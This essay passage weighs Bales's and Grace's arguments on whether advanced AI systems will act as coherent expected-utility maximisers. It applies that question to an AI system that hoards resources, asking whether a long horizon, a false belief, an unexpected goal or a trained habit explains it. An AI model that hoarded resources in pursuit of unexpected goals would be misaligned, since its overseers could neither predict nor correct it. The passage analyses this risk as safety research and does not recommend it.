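How an observer should interpret hoarding by an advanced AI system depends partly on how well such systems plan. If they are nearly ideal maximisers, the likely causes are a long horizon, a false belief or an unexpected goal. Otherwise, the cause could also be a bad habit or a poor calculation.

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) examines an argument that AI systems with roughly human abilities or better will act as if they maximised expected utility. On this argument, agents that don't act this way will accept a series of trades that guarantees them a loss, like Omohundro's driver who goes in circles. Developers will work hard to make their systems competent, so advanced systems won't accept such trades. We can therefore predict what these systems will do by treating them as expected-utility maximisers.

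Bales rejects every step. One of the conditions for maximising expected utility is *continuity*, which implies that an agent will accept a small enough risk of something bad for the sake of something better. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid any risk of a terrible outcome, whether 10%, 0.1% or smaller. This may be unwise, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because the agent avoids a risk each time it pays.

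He also doubts that developers will remove every weakness of this kind. Many company boards decide by majority vote, even though three directors with consistent preferences can together prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Companies keep this practice despite strong competition, presumably because rivals seldom exploit it or because voting has other benefits. Making an AI system fully consistent would take effort that developers could put into other abilities, and exact maximisation is computationally intractable if the system represents the world in enough detail. Consistency would also give the system limited protection, because someone could still exploit it with false information.

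Bales agrees with Shah that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Knowing that a system is a maximiser therefore doesn't help us predict what it will do unless we also know something about its goals and beliefs.

Grace makes the best case on the other side. An agent that notices it is wasting what it values has a reason to change, its developers have a reason to change it, and more coherent competitors have an advantage over it. She expects such changes to make an agent less wasteful without giving it bizarre new goals. If a program sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen, it will probably settle on a figure in between, and it is unlikely to start valuing one particular sequence of purchases. Consistent agents also tend to have larger effects, because they don't undo their own work. A company that alternated between three chief executives with different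 plans would achieve less than under any one of them.

Grace and Bales disagree less than it first appears. Grace doesn't claim that these pressures will make advanced AI fully coherent, and she notes that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. Bales accepts that development may push AI systems towards the ideal, especially in situations they meet often or where others are likely to exploit them. Neither estimates how strong the push is. Despite any such push, Gemini 3 Pro, a capable model from late 2025, made tool calls that reduced its accuracy.

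Pressure of this kind should remove some forms of over-investment much sooner than others. The workshop machine that spends 40 hours on tools instead of 25 loses only 4% of its output, which its developers may never notice. If the workshop closes after 50 hours and the habitual machine still spends 40 on tools, it makes 18 boxes instead of 50, a loss of 64%. But if it seldom meets such a short deadline, training may leave the habit in place. So when a highly developed system wastes a lot on preparation in familiar conditions, poor calculation is an unlikely explanation, and an observer should first check the system's horizon, beliefs and goal. In unfamiliar conditions, the observer should consider a trained habit just as seriously.
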